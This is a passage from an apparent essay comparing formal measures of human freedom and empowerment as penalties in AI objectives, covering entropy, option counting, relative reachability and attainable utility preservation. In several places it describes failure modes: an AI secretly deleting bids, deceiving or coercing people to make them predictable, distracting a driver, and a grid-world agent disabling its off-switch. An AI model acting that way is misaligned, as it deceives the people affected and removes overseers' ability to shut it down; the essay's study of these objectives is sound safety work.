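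The entropy version and the chance version disagree about the locked rooms (case A). H(S|A) stays at 0, but the chance of getting into a locked room falls from 100% to 0%. They also disagree about a robot that permanently moves every sign one door along. Each sign then reliably leads to one room, so H(S|A) is 0, but a newcomer who trusts the signs never gets the room they want.

The entropy version also leaves out choices that people have stopped making, because H(S|A) weights each choice by how often the person makes it. If the robot turns the third room into a gamble and the person learns to avoid it, that choice has no weight and the penalty returns to zero. C(g) still shows the loss, because it depends on what would happen if the person wanted the third room.

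### One more bidder

The disagreement is sharper in an auction. A person bids against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so a bid of 80 wins 80% of the time. Then an AI joins, and its bid follows the same distribution, independently of the rival's. The person now has to beat both, so a bid of 80 wins 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

| Person's bid | Chance of winning before the AI joins | Chance after | Uncertainty about the result before | Uncertainty after |
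|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 9% | 0.88 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 0.72 bits | 0.94 bits |

For the bid of 80, both versions show a constraint. The person who bids 30 loses more than two-thirds of their chance of winning, but this counts as an improvement under the entropy version because a bidder who loses 91% of the time can predict the result better than one who loses 70% of the time. Entropy is highest when winning and losing are equally likely and falls equally in either direction, so a near-certain loss scores as well as a near-certain win.

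The turning point is a bid of about 62, below which the AI's arrival reduces uncertainty. This includes a bid of 50, even though its chance of winning drops the most, by 25 percentage points. If the person's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average chance of winning falls from a half to a third, and H(S|A) falls from 0.72 to 0.59 bits. R is then negative, so the AI receives a bonus for joining. With enough AIs, even a person who bids 80 appears better off than at the start. Against ten rivals in total, that bid wins 11% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.49 bits.

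The chance version is therefore more faithful to the definition, which is about people getting what they choose. It also requires more information, because estimating C(g) takes a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, while a log of choices and results is enough to estimate H(S|A).

### Why the AI may not join

The chance version has a different problem in the auction. At every bid between 0 and 100, the AI's arrival makes the person less likely to win. The AI is penalized for this even though it bid by the rules, as the human rival did, and it could avoid the penalty only by bidding so low that it never won.

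This follows from the AI's being an independent actor. Let M stand for what the AI does. The uncertainty that remains after the person's choice then splits into two parts:

H(S|A) = I(M;S|A) + H(S|A,M)

I(M;S|A) is how much learning the AI's behaviour would reduce your uncertainty about the outcome if you already knew the person's choice. H(S|A,M) is the uncertainty from everything else. When nothing else is uncertain, as in the undisturbed corridor, H(S|A) can stay at zero only if the AI's behaviour makes no difference to the outcome or the person's choice already settles what the AI will do. A lift meets the second condition because it goes to the third floor when you press 3, but anything that acts for its own reasons and affects the outcome meets neither.

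The same thing happens wherever people's results depend on one another:

- In a queue for the last concert ticket, a person who used to arrive first has a 50% chance if an AI is equally likely to get there before them. With plenty of tickets they still wait longer, which lowers the discounted chance.
- A person living alone chooses between two films and always sees the one they chose. Give an AI an equal vote, with a coin toss to settle ties, and they see it 75% of the time.
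- Any entrant to a chess tournament who could beat the favourite makes the favourite less likely to win.
- An AI that buys flour leaves less of it for other customers, and may push the price beyond what one of them can pay.

Conversation may be the hardest case. People ask questions because they can't predict the answers, and a good answer often takes the discussion somewhere neither person planned. An AI that never made the course of a conversation less certain could say only what the other person already expected.

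A smaller weight on the penalty would let the AI join the auction, but it would also reduce the penalty for sabotage. If the AI stays out of the auction and secretly deletes one in five of the person's bids, a bid of 80 wins 64% of the time, the same as when the AI competes honestly. The chance version therefore gives the two acts the same penalty for that bid.

### Making other people predictable

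An AI can also raise people's certainty, sometimes in objectionable ways. Each person's outcomes depend partly on what other people do. If the rival in the auction always bid 50, a bid of 80 would always win and a bid of 30 would always lose, so neither outcome would be uncertain. Under the entropy version, the AI therefore gains by persuading, paying or frightening the rival into always making the same bid. Under the chance version, it gains more by keeping the rival away, because then every bid wins.

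Designers could penalise losses and give no credit for gains, but this leaves a loophole. The AI can join the auction and arrange for the rival to stay at home. The person still faces one opponent and has the same chance of winning, so there is no loss to penalise.

If the penalty also covers the rival's chances, shutting the rival out counts heavily against the AI. Habit is harder to penalise, because someone who takes the same train and orders the same lunch every day still gets what they choose, and their routine makes life more certain for everybody around them. Under the entropy version, a town would score very well if all its residents repeated the same day for ever. The objective was meant to protect people's confidence that their choices work, but when several people are involved, it also rewards certainty about what other people will do, which prisons greatly increase.

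Algorithms may already have made people more predictable without any instruction to protect certainty. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that social media algorithms, which typically select content to get more clicks, learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He adds, more tentatively, that this may contribute to polarization and extremism. Those algorithms were rewarded for predictability only because it led to more clicks, whereas an objective that penalised uncertainty would reward it directly.

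Heitzig and Potham choose one of their settings specifically to give the robot a reason to reduce uncertainty, and they acknowledge a related risk that it might deceive people. In their theory, what one person can achieve depends on how others behave, and therefore on what people expect of each other. For example, two neighbours might both benefit from sharing a well, but each suspects that the other will drain it. A robot could get them to share by giving each a false belief about the other. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might do this where accurate beliefs would leave people less able to reach their goals, although they offer no formal analysis. They suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. That would discourage lying, but it would not penalise a robot that made people more predictable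 and described their behaviour accurately.

### Entitlement, consent and the human newcomer

Bidders in an auction have a right to have their bids counted and to win if theirs is the highest, but not to win otherwise. A penalty for constraining people could therefore protect only the outcomes they are entitled to. Deleting someone's bid would then count as constraining them, but outbidding them would not, which fits ordinary opinion.

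However, such rights cover little of daily life. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) point out in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that most permissions are "naked", meaning that you may do something but others have no general duty to keep out of your way. A man's wife is allowed to get to the bathroom before him, and his neighbour is allowed to mow the lawn in the daytime even if it spoils his nap. We tolerate this partly because wives and neighbours have other things to do, which limits how often they get in our way. But an AI could outbid the same man at every auction for the rest of his life without infringing any of his rights.

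Entitlement may also have no bearing on what a constraint is. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a conception of freedom that leaves out moral judgements. The blog post *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) sets out their argument and gives the example of a justly punished prisoner. We would still call the prisoner unfree, and locking someone up still needs a justification. An AI that ignored every justified constraint would have no reason to choose the less constraining of two permissible ways of doing its job.

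Consent is another possible test. People who enter a chess tournament accept that they may lose, so an AI opponent does them no wrong if they knew it might take part. This test works reasonably well when it is clear who belongs to the group. In an open auction, the seller may welcome the AI while the other bidders would rather it didn't take part. If every bidder has a veto, the AI will seldom join. If agreeing to the auction's rules counts as consent to any bidder who follows them, the other bidders have no protection against an AI with unlimited money. Voting is harder still, because any decision that isn't unanimous goes against somebody's wishes.

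A constraint is still a constraint when the person consents to it. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, recalls Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast. On the simplest account of freedom, any prevention by other people makes you unfree, so Ulysses is unfree to steer even though he asked to be tied up. His request makes it acceptable to tie him up. An objective that exempts constraints people have agreed to also gives the AI a strong reason to obtain their agreement, including by pressure or deceit.

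A change of baseline looks more promising. Designers can compare the AI with an ordinary human newcomer instead of comparing the auction with and without the AI. If the newcomer's bid would also have been spread evenly from 0 to 100, an AI that bids the same way incurs no penalty. A richer AI, whose bids are spread evenly from 50 to 100, is penalised because it lowers the chance that a bid of 80 wins to 48%, compared with 64% against the human newcomer, and leaves a bid of 30 with no chance. This comparison needs no theory of rights, and it captures what people have most reason to fear in an AI competitor, that it may be richer, faster or more persistent than they are.

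But this comparison works only if another person might really have joined the auction. If nobody else would have come, comparing the AI with an imaginary person excuses a real loss. The comparison also fails when there are several copies of the AI. Nine AIs, each no tougher than one human newcomer, would all escape the penalty, yet together they would reduce the chance that a bid of 80 wins from 80% to 11%. Designers would have to compare all the AIs together with the number of people who would actually have come, and if that number is zero, the AI would again have to stay out.

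### Freedom that depends on someone's goodwill

Both versions of the penalty depend on probabilities. Suppose the robot has a master key and could lock any door at any time, but does so on only one morning in a thousand. The person's chance of reaching the chosen room falls by a tenth of a percentage point, and H(S|A) rises by about 0.01 bits. If the robot never uses the key, both penalties are zero, but according to the republican tradition in political philosophy, the person may still be unfree.

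Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, understands freedom as non-domination. The standard example is a slave whose master could interfere at any time but never does, perhaps because the master is kind or because the slave takes care to please. According to Moen, Pettit objects that if only actual interference counted, people could free themselves simply by currying favour with whoever has power over them. He therefore requires the absence of interference to be robust, meaning that it holds both in the actual world and across a range of possible worlds in which other people feel differently about you. He counts only arbitrary interference, which is roughly interference that the powerful can carry out as they please, without punishment and without any institution forcing them to respect your interests. By this standard the master key constrains the person every day, unless something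 outside the robot controls how it uses the key.

The word "arbitrary" causes difficulties. Pettit calls interference arbitrary when it fails to match the interests that people themselves avow, so he denies that the word involves a moral judgement. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, List and Valentini reply that almost every democratic law, including tax law, goes against some citizen's avowed interests. Either those citizens are unfree under a fair democracy, or someone has to decide which interests are legitimate. An AI whose penalty used Pettit's definition would need someone to make that decision for it.

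List and Valentini keep robustness and drop the condition that interference must be arbitrary. On their account, called freedom as independence, you are free to do something only if relevant constraints on doing it are robustly absent, whether or not those constraints would be justified. They also reject the suggestion that a small enough probability of interference can be ignored, because a master's power over a slave needs to be justified however unlikely the master is to use it.

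Carter and Shnayderman object that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is ever free to do anything. Any driver could run you over at a crossing, and any waiter could poison your lunch. In their example, Mark's wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he sleeps. She has no wish to, but neither does the kindly slave owner wish to interfere. If her ability to stab Mark already takes away all his freedom, an actual attack could take away nothing more. A penalty built on this principle would fail as the causal definition does. A robot able to lock doors would incur the full penalty whether it locked them or not, so the penalty would give it no reason to leave them open.

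Their alternative is to weight each possible interference by how probable it would be if the person attempted the act. This is very close to the chance version of lost certainty. It accounts for much of what is wrong with the slave's position, since anything that might displease the master has a poor chance of success, even if the slave never attempts it. It also distinguishes cases that the other view treats alike. List and Valentini discuss how the US Patriot Act, which expanded the government's security powers, affects Joe, an insurance worker in rural South Dakota. Carter and Shnayderman compare Joe with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics in the United States. The law affects the two men's freedom equally if only the possibility of interference matters, but it affects Musa's far more if probability matters.

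The probability of interference is the more workable basis for an AI's penalty, but the AI's own model has to supply that probability. This weakness matters more for machines than for spouses. A robot that wrongly predicts that it will never use the master key incurs no penalty for holding it. That is a good reason to restrict who or what holds such keys, even if a measure of constraint can't count every unused key.

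Moen's objection applies to any attempt to make outcomes secure. Protecting people from interference means stopping others from interfering, which is itself interference. An electric fence secures the owner's use of an estate by keeping everybody else off it. Similarly, to guarantee that a bid of 80 wins, an AI would have to shut out everyone who might bid more. The more kinds of interference a definition counts, the less protection it can require, and List and Valentini's account counts the most kinds and requires the most protection. Moen argues that complete security is impossible for even a single action, because there is always some possible world in which another person prevents it, except in the case of Robinson Crusoe on an island that nobody can reach.

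## Counting removed options as a constraint

When the robot locks two of the four rooms (case A), the person's remaining choices stay perfectly reliable. But the robot has removed two options, because the person can no longer enter those rooms.

This definition lets an AI take part in more of ordinary life than the others do. Someone bidding against a rival who can bid from 0 to 100 can guarantee a win by bidding 100, and still can after an AI with the same range of bids joins the auction. A lower bid never guaranteed a win, so the AI removes no option by competing. The AI can also hold a conversation, since the other person can still say whatever they like. But it does remove an option if it gets an equal vote on which film to watch with someone who used to decide alone, or if it buys the last concert ticket just before a person who would have got it.

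Taken strictly, though, the definition protects very little, because most of what people want depends on somebody else's agreement. In a simple market, people can be sure of having only the goods they already own, because the other side can refuse any trade. Under the definition, a shop run by an AI could turn a customer away without removing any of their options. Designers would probably have to count an outcome as an option if the person had a good enough chance of bringing it about, and then decide what chance is good enough.

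Economists have studied how to compare sets of options, but mostly without asking how people come to have them. Ryan's (2012) survey, *Freedom of Opportunity*, takes the available options as given and so leaves out "negative freedoms", which concern interference by other people.

### Why simple counting is hard to avoid

The obvious way to measure how much freedom of choice a set of options offers is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions must rank sets this way. In their notation, A ≽ B means set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, ≻ means it offers more, and ~ means they offer the same amount.

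- No choice: {x} ~ {y}. A person who can enter only the first room has as much freedom of choice as a person who can enter only the third, namely none.
- Some choice: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two rooms offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any option z that is in neither set. Opening the same extra room to two people doesn't change which of them has more freedom, and neither does closing it to both.

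The theorem is that the only ranking meeting all three conditions (and ranking sets consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) is

A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|

where |A| is the number of options in A.

The four rooms show why. By the no-choice condition, room 1 alone ranks equally with room 3 alone. Adding room 2 to both gives {1, 2} ~ {2, 3}. Room 2 alone also ranks equally with room 4 alone, and adding room 3 to both gives {2, 3} ~ {3, 4}. So {1, 2} ranks equally with {3, 4}, although the two sets have no room in common. The same steps show that any two sets of the same size rank equally. For sets of different sizes, {1, 2} ranks above {1}, so after adding room 3 to both, {1, 2, 3} ranks above {1, 3}, and so on for larger sets.

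Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". To find out which condition was responsible for it, Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, kept the condition about having no choice and weakened the other two. He let a second option add nothing, and he required independence only when options are added, not when they are removed. The rules that satisfy these weaker conditions count options up to some number and then stop, so a sixth room might add nothing to five. They still ignore what the options are, so the condition responsible for this is the one about having no choice, which treats all sets of one option as equal.

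People's ordinary judgements seem to agree with the theorem, at least about the word "freedom". *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Each person made 15 comparisons between lists of hospitals available to two identical patients. When asked which list gave more freedom of choice, a large majority answered as if they were counting the hospitals. When asked which list was better overall, people more often went by the quality of the hospitals, although their rules varied a good deal. More than 80% preferred the freer list at least once when its best hospital was no better than the other list's, and they did so in 48% of all such cases. The survey suggests that people would mind an AI removing options they were never going to use. It doesn't show that they want ever longer lists of options for themselves, because the lists were short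 and the participants were choosing for somebody else.

### Duplicates, bad options and harmful ones

The best-known objection to counting is that it treats near-duplicates as separate options. If one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car, they have equal freedom under the no-choice condition. If each also gets a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, but a train and a car surely offer more choice than two cars that differ only in color. In the corridor, a robot would get the same penalty for locking one of two identical storerooms as for locking the only library.

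The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options because some are worthless. He imagined someone who wants to walk home but may only hop there on one leg, and compared this with a situation where they may only walk normally. Each case has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call the person equally free in both. Adding permission to hop would also hardly increase the freedom of someone who can already walk. Similarly, Gustafsson argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that an option adds nothing to the intrinsic value of someone's freedom if any rational person must rank it below the options already available.

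Ignoring such options does not easily repair the theorem, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed in 1982 with an argument that fits Sen's example. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then adding walking to a set that contains only hopping should increase freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to a set that contains only walking should not change freedom, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. But if all single-option sets offer equal freedom, then {walk} ~ {hop}, which contradicts the other two statements. Anyone who discounts bad options therefore has to give up the idea that people with no choice are equally unfree.

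An extra option can also harm the person who has it, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982). Deciding takes time and effort, and other people can pressure the person beforehand or blame them for their choice. If parents can test for a condition before birth, they may have to explain why they skipped the test. Similarly, a robber has a reason to threaten a night cashier who can open the safe, even if the cashier never intends to open it. People may also prefer less choice. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants valued a whole menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they were afraid of choosing badly.

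These objections have practical consequences for an AI. If a robot's objective counts removed options, the robot gets the same penalty for locking a room with a gas leak as for locking a safe one, and the penalty doesn't depend on which rooms people use.

### Weighting the options

A designer can deal with duplicates by grouping similar options. In a later paper (2000), Pattanaik and Xu started from a list of which pairs of options are similar. As Ryan explains, their rule sorts a set into as few groups as possible, with all the members of each group similar to one another, and values the set by the number of groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and a car form two. Sometimes more than one grouping is possible. If room 1 is similar to room 2 and room 2 is similar to room 3, but rooms 1 and 3 are quite different, then room 2 can be grouped with either of the others. Both groupings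 have two groups, so the count is still well defined in this case.

Other rules measure the range of options. Klemisch-Ahlert's 1993 proposal, described in Ryan's survey, represents options as points in space, and a new point between existing ones does not increase the range. If only range counts, someone who can set a room to 15 or 25 degrees gains nothing from also being able to set it to 20, even though that is probably the temperature they want.

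Bad and harmful options call for weights based on value. Foster mentions the simplest version, in which each option x has a weight w(x) and the freedom of a set is the sum of its weights:

W(A) = Σ w(x)

If the library has a weight of 5 and the other three rooms have a weight of 1 each, then locking the library removes 5 of the total weight of 8, and locking two of the other rooms removes 2. Hopping home could have a weight near 0, and the ability to open the safe could have a negative weight.

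But weighting options requires a theory of what people want, and the objective was attractive because it did not need one. Somebody has to decide whether the colour of a car is trivial, or whether two rooms are alike when a person's best friend works in one of them. Negative weights are the most dangerous, because they reward an AI for taking away options its designers thought were bad for people.

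One compromise is to treat the person's preferences as uncertain. Foster describes an approach due to Kenneth Arrow, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have and then averages how good the best available option would be. In the corridor, let the person's favourite room score 4, the next 3, and so on down to 1, and let every order of preference be equally likely. With all four rooms open, the average best score is 4. With three it is 3.75, with two 3.33 and with one 2.5. A designer who claims to know nothing about what people want would therefore rank sets exactly as counting does, although removing an option lowers the score more when fewer remain. Once the designer has evidence that some preferences are more common than others, the ranking can differ from the count.

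Even then the count isn't fully neutral, because someone has to decide what qualifies as one option. Suppose the first room has 37 chairs and each of the other three has one. A robot that locks those three removes three-quarters of the rooms but only 3 of the 40 places to sit.

### Penalties based on the AI's own options

The best-known penalties of this kind in AI safety count what the AI itself could still do. Relative reachability, the distance measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper on baselines, is the closest to simple counting. It looks at every possible state of the world and penalises the AI for each one that has become harder for it to reach than it would have been in the baseline:

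R = (1/N) Σ max(0, r₀(x) − r₁(x))

N is the number of states, r₀(x) is how reachable state x would be for the AI in the baseline, and r₁(x) is how reachable it is now. A state's reachability is 1 if the AI is already in it and 0 if the AI can never reach it. If the designers discount for delay, reachability falls with each step needed to reach the state. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

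Suppose that a state records which of the four doors are locked, so there are 16 states. In the baseline, all the doors are open and the robot can lock or unlock any of them, so it can reach every state. If it locks two doors and destroys the keys, it can reach only the four states in which those two doors are locked. Without discounting, R is 12/16, or 0.75. If the robot locks the doors but keeps the keys, the person in the corridor is just as locked out, but R is 0 because the robot can still reach all 16 states. Discounting by 1% per step raises R only to 0.005, because unlocking the doors takes two steps.

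Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explains why the relative reachability measure adds up losses over all states. An earlier idea was to penalise an AI for making its starting state unreachable. If the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the AI then incurs the full penalty and has no reason to avoid further damage. In a small grid world that tested this, an agent had to reach a goal, but a box was in the way, and the agent could move it only by pushing. On the short route, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. On a longer route, it left the box where it could still be moved. The agent and the box could not both return to their starting positions after either route, so the penalty for leaving the starting state was the same, and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability it took the longer route, because a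 box stuck in a corner puts more states out of reach.

Krakovna noted that a realistic world has too many states to check, and that an agent doesn't know all of them when it starts to learn. She expected that a selection of representative states could serve as an approximation. She also accepted that people might care about some effects that don't reduce future options.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designers choose a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for an action a is

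R(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

where Qᵢ(a) is the most of auxiliary reward i that the AI could expect to collect after taking the action, and Qᵢ(∅) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step.

The linen robot might have two auxiliary rewards, one for controlling storage space and one for reaching the far end of the corridor quickly. Taking the only keys to two rooms raises the value it can attain on the first from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the value on the second from 0.8 to 0.7. The penalty is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, whereas a penalty that counted only losses would be 0.1. Attainable utility preservation therefore discourages an AI from gaining power as well as from losing it.

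This made a difference in one of the five grid worlds in the 2020 paper, where the agent was about to be switched off and could prevent this by disabling the switch on its way to the goal. The agent left the switch alone with attainable utility preservation but disabled it with relative reachability, since staying on removed none of its options. With attainable utility preservation, it behaved as intended in all five worlds. The other four tested whether it would trap a box, bump into a person, undo its own good deeds or interfere with somebody's sushi.

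Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building patterns in marked places, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed other patterns that its reward did not cover. A single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many of these side effects, with a modest loss of performance. This was an advance on hand-made grids of a few squares, but SafeLife contained no people, and its patterns had no options to lose.

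Turner's penalty measures what the AI can do, but his theory of impact was about people. Posting as TurnTrout (2019), he argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that an event such as losing your keys or being locked in a room matters to you because it changes how well you can achieve what you want, not because the world is physically different afterwards. He described the penalty as a way to stop an AI from catastrophically disempowering people, on the understanding that the AI would not go out of its way to empower them.

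Measuring people's prospects directly has its own problem, because an AI that protects what people expect to achieve can succeed by deceiving them. A commenter on that post pointed out that people can value things that exist only in their picture of the world, such as the happiness of ghosts. TurnTrout added the case of a person who is driving towards a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. The realisation would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so the AI distracts them.

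### Penalties based on other people's options

An AI's own abilities are a poor guide to other people's when the two differ. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, tested this in a simulated kitchen. One agent prepares a meal and leaves, and then another uses the kitchen. The first agent gets its ordinary reward, r₁, and on finishing it also gets a reward for the state s in which it leaves the kitchen. Without discounting, its total is

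α₁ × (sum of r₁) + α₂ × F(s)

The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls "caring coefficients", set how much the agent's own task and the later users count. F(s) depends on V(s), the reward a later user can expect when starting from s. F can be the average of V(s) over the possible later users, or the lowest V(s) among them. A third version takes the average but caps each user's value at its level before the first agent acted, so the agent is penalised for harming later users but not rewarded for helping them.

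Suppose the robot finds a shared key four steps from both Ann and Ben, and a user loses 1 point for each step. The robot could move the key to a hook one step from Ann and six from Ben. This would raise the average from −4 to −3.5, so under the first version the robot moves the key. The value for the worse-off user would fall from −4 to −6, so under the second version the robot leaves the key where it is. Under the third version Ann's gain doesn't count, so the average would fall from −4 to −5 and the robot again leaves the key where it is.

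The kitchen experiments compared the average version with two alternatives, one with no extra reward and one with an extra reward for the agent's own ability to carry out the later tasks. The second alternative was modelled on the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, but without their imaginary second agent. The table gives the extra steps the first agent took, followed by the extra steps the next agent needed.

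| Scenario | No extra reward | Reward for the agent's own future ability | Reward for the next agent's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge ruins the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, 2 fewer | 1, 2 fewer |

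In the peanut scenario, the agent that considered its own future cleaned the kitchen but did not disinfect it, because it had no allergy. In the salt scenario, the tall agent put the salt on the top shelf. Only the agent that considered the next cook's abilities made the kitchen fully usable in all four scenarios.

A further test varied α₂ in a world where agents fetch materials and build boxes in a locked factory with a single key. At α₂ = 0, the first agent left without returning the key, and the second could build nothing. With a small positive weight, the first agent returned the key and lost little or no reward by doing so. With a large weight, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, but the effort lost it more reward than the second agent gained, so their average reward fell.

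Alamdari and colleagues did not address where a realistic model of other people's rewards would come from. Their method also measures welfare more than options, so if the next cook wants only salad, an agent can ruin every ingredient that salad doesn't need without penalty.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count lost options directly. They list goals that other agents might have, and the penalty is the total weight of those that were possible at the start and are no longer possible after the AI has carried out its plan:

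R = Σ w(g, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer reach goal g, otherwise 0]

If the four rooms are the goals and each has a weight of 1, locking two doors gives a penalty of 2, regardless of who keeps the keys. In the paper's own example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route cuts the animals off from all three goals, so the penalty is 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and can reduce the penalty to 1 by choosing the right ones.

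The raccoon can then reach the fountain, but not by the path it had planned. Klassen and colleagues therefore define a second score that counts the plans that no longer work, and the same route scores 2 on it. People might reasonably care about both scores. If a robot blocks the usual way to the library, for example, people can still get there, but they have to work out a new route.

If the weights represent how likely each goal is, the AI minimises the chance of blocking whatever the next agent turns out to want. They can instead represent how important it is to keep a goal available even if nobody is expected to pursue it, which is closer to what people usually mean by freedom. In both papers the AI acts first and the others act afterwards. This is a reasonable model of a shared kitchen, where people can take turns, but not of a crowded corridor, where everyone moves at once. In the planning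 paper, each action also has a fixed result.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 still use parts of this method, such as the comparison with doing nothing, but Heitzig and Potham's theory drops any score for the AI's own abilities.

### Measuring another agent's choice without knowing its goals

Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques wanted an AI to help another agent without having any list of its goals. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), they rewarded the AI for increasing the other agent's choice, which they measured in three ways:

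- Discrete choice is the number of different states in which the other agent might be after a given number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, H(S).
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the other agent's next action, H(A).

Immediate choice takes the least computation because it requires no prediction beyond the next action. The researchers tested these rewards in grid worlds, in a foraging game and in a game of tag where the AI could protect the agent being chased. The AI learned useful behavior, such as opening a door for the other agent, without receiving that agent's reward. It performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better.

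The four cases in the corridor show what these measures pick up.

| Case | Rooms where the person might end up | Entropy of the final room | Entropy of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A. Locks two rooms | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B. Shuffles the signs | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| C. Shares the corridor | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| D. Recommends a room | 4 | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

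All three measures fall when the robot locks doors, but none changes when it shuffles the signs, even though the person can then no longer choose a room.

### When chance counts as choice

The definition of mutual information shows what has gone wrong. Rearranged, it reads

H(S) = I(A;S) + H(S|A)

The spread of outcomes is the variety that comes from the person's choice plus the variety that comes from everything else. If each choice has one fixed result, the second term is zero, and spread is a fair measure of what people control. When chance also affects the result, spread gives variety from chance the same weight as variety from choice.

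An AI rewarded for the spread of outcomes can earn more by making them more random. Suppose the person likes the first room best, going there 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. H(S) is then 1.36 bits. By shuffling the signs, the robot raises it to 2 bits and earns a bonus of 0.64 bits, while the person's chance of reaching the room they choose falls to one in four. If the person always goes to the first room, shuffling the signs earns the full 2 bits. Entropy over a fixed list of outcomes is highest when all of them are equally likely, so an AI that maximised the variety of what happens to people would try to randomise their outcomes, for example by swapping the labels in a pharmacy or the destinations on trains.

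Foster explains that more options are good for someone only if that person does the choosing. If the option is picked at random, adding a poor one lowers what the person can expect. If an enemy picks, a new option can only make things worse. Suppose the four rooms are worth 10, 6, 4 and 0 to the person. If they choose for themselves, they get 10. If the signs are shuffled, they get 5 on average, and locking the worst room would raise this to 6.67. If an enemy chooses, they get 0. Counting rooms doesn't distinguish these three cases, because all four rooms are on the menu in each.

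Some people have still proposed variety as a goal for AI. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a forum post, assumes that in the worst case humans will build an AI that maximises something. The post argues that the least harmful thing for it to maximise is the "diversity of states in the universe", together with the "optionality" of as many beings as possible. Part of the motive is distrust of models of human preferences, because an AI that acted on a wrong model might change people to fit it.

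The post responds to the objection that any jumble of states is diverse by arguing that true diversity is qualitative, so 1010101010 has fewer dimensions of diversity than 0123456789. States also count for more the further apart they are, and a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. This rules out the dullest ways of scoring well, such as flipping a switch back and forth forever, but it doesn't rule out randomness. A digit that is equally likely to be any of the ten has an entropy of 3.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether a person or a ten-sided die picks it. A lottery between a cat, a chair and a thunderstorm would also score very well on qualitative distance. Somebody also has to supply the distances, which makes the measure less neutral, just as grouping the cars did.

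The reply also argues that the universe can't keep producing new kinds of states without ecosystems, so an AI that thinks far enough ahead has to look after them and weigh each action by the states it might destroy as well as those it creates. The post also says that choices should not destroy the meaningful choices of others, and calls some added uncertainty "more a feature than a bug" because it leaves people room to act in ways the AI would consider less than ideal.

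The long view is a sensible answer to an AI that would burn down a forest to scatter the ashes in interesting patterns. It works much less well for the robot in the corridor, which can shuffle the signs every morning without destroying any room, person or ecosystem. The condition about meaningful choices would forbid the shuffling, but only if the AI can tell which choices affect the outcome, and it can't learn that from the diversity of states.

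## Combining choice and certainty in one measure

The entropy of the final room, H(S), includes variety that comes from chance, which is why the robot that shuffles the signs does so well on it. Empowerment leaves that variety out. In symbols, it is

E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

where the maximum runs over all the ways in which the person might choose. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains that only the pattern of choices varies, while the link between choices and results stays fixed.

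Empowerment falls both when options disappear and when results become unreliable, so it can be used to compare the two kinds of loss. If the person reached the chosen room only 81% of the time, and otherwise ended up in one of the other rooms with equal probability, their empowerment would be 1 bit, the same as with two rooms locked (case A). If two rooms were locked and the person reached the chosen one of the other two 90% of the time, it would be 0.53 bits.

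### Empowerment as an objective

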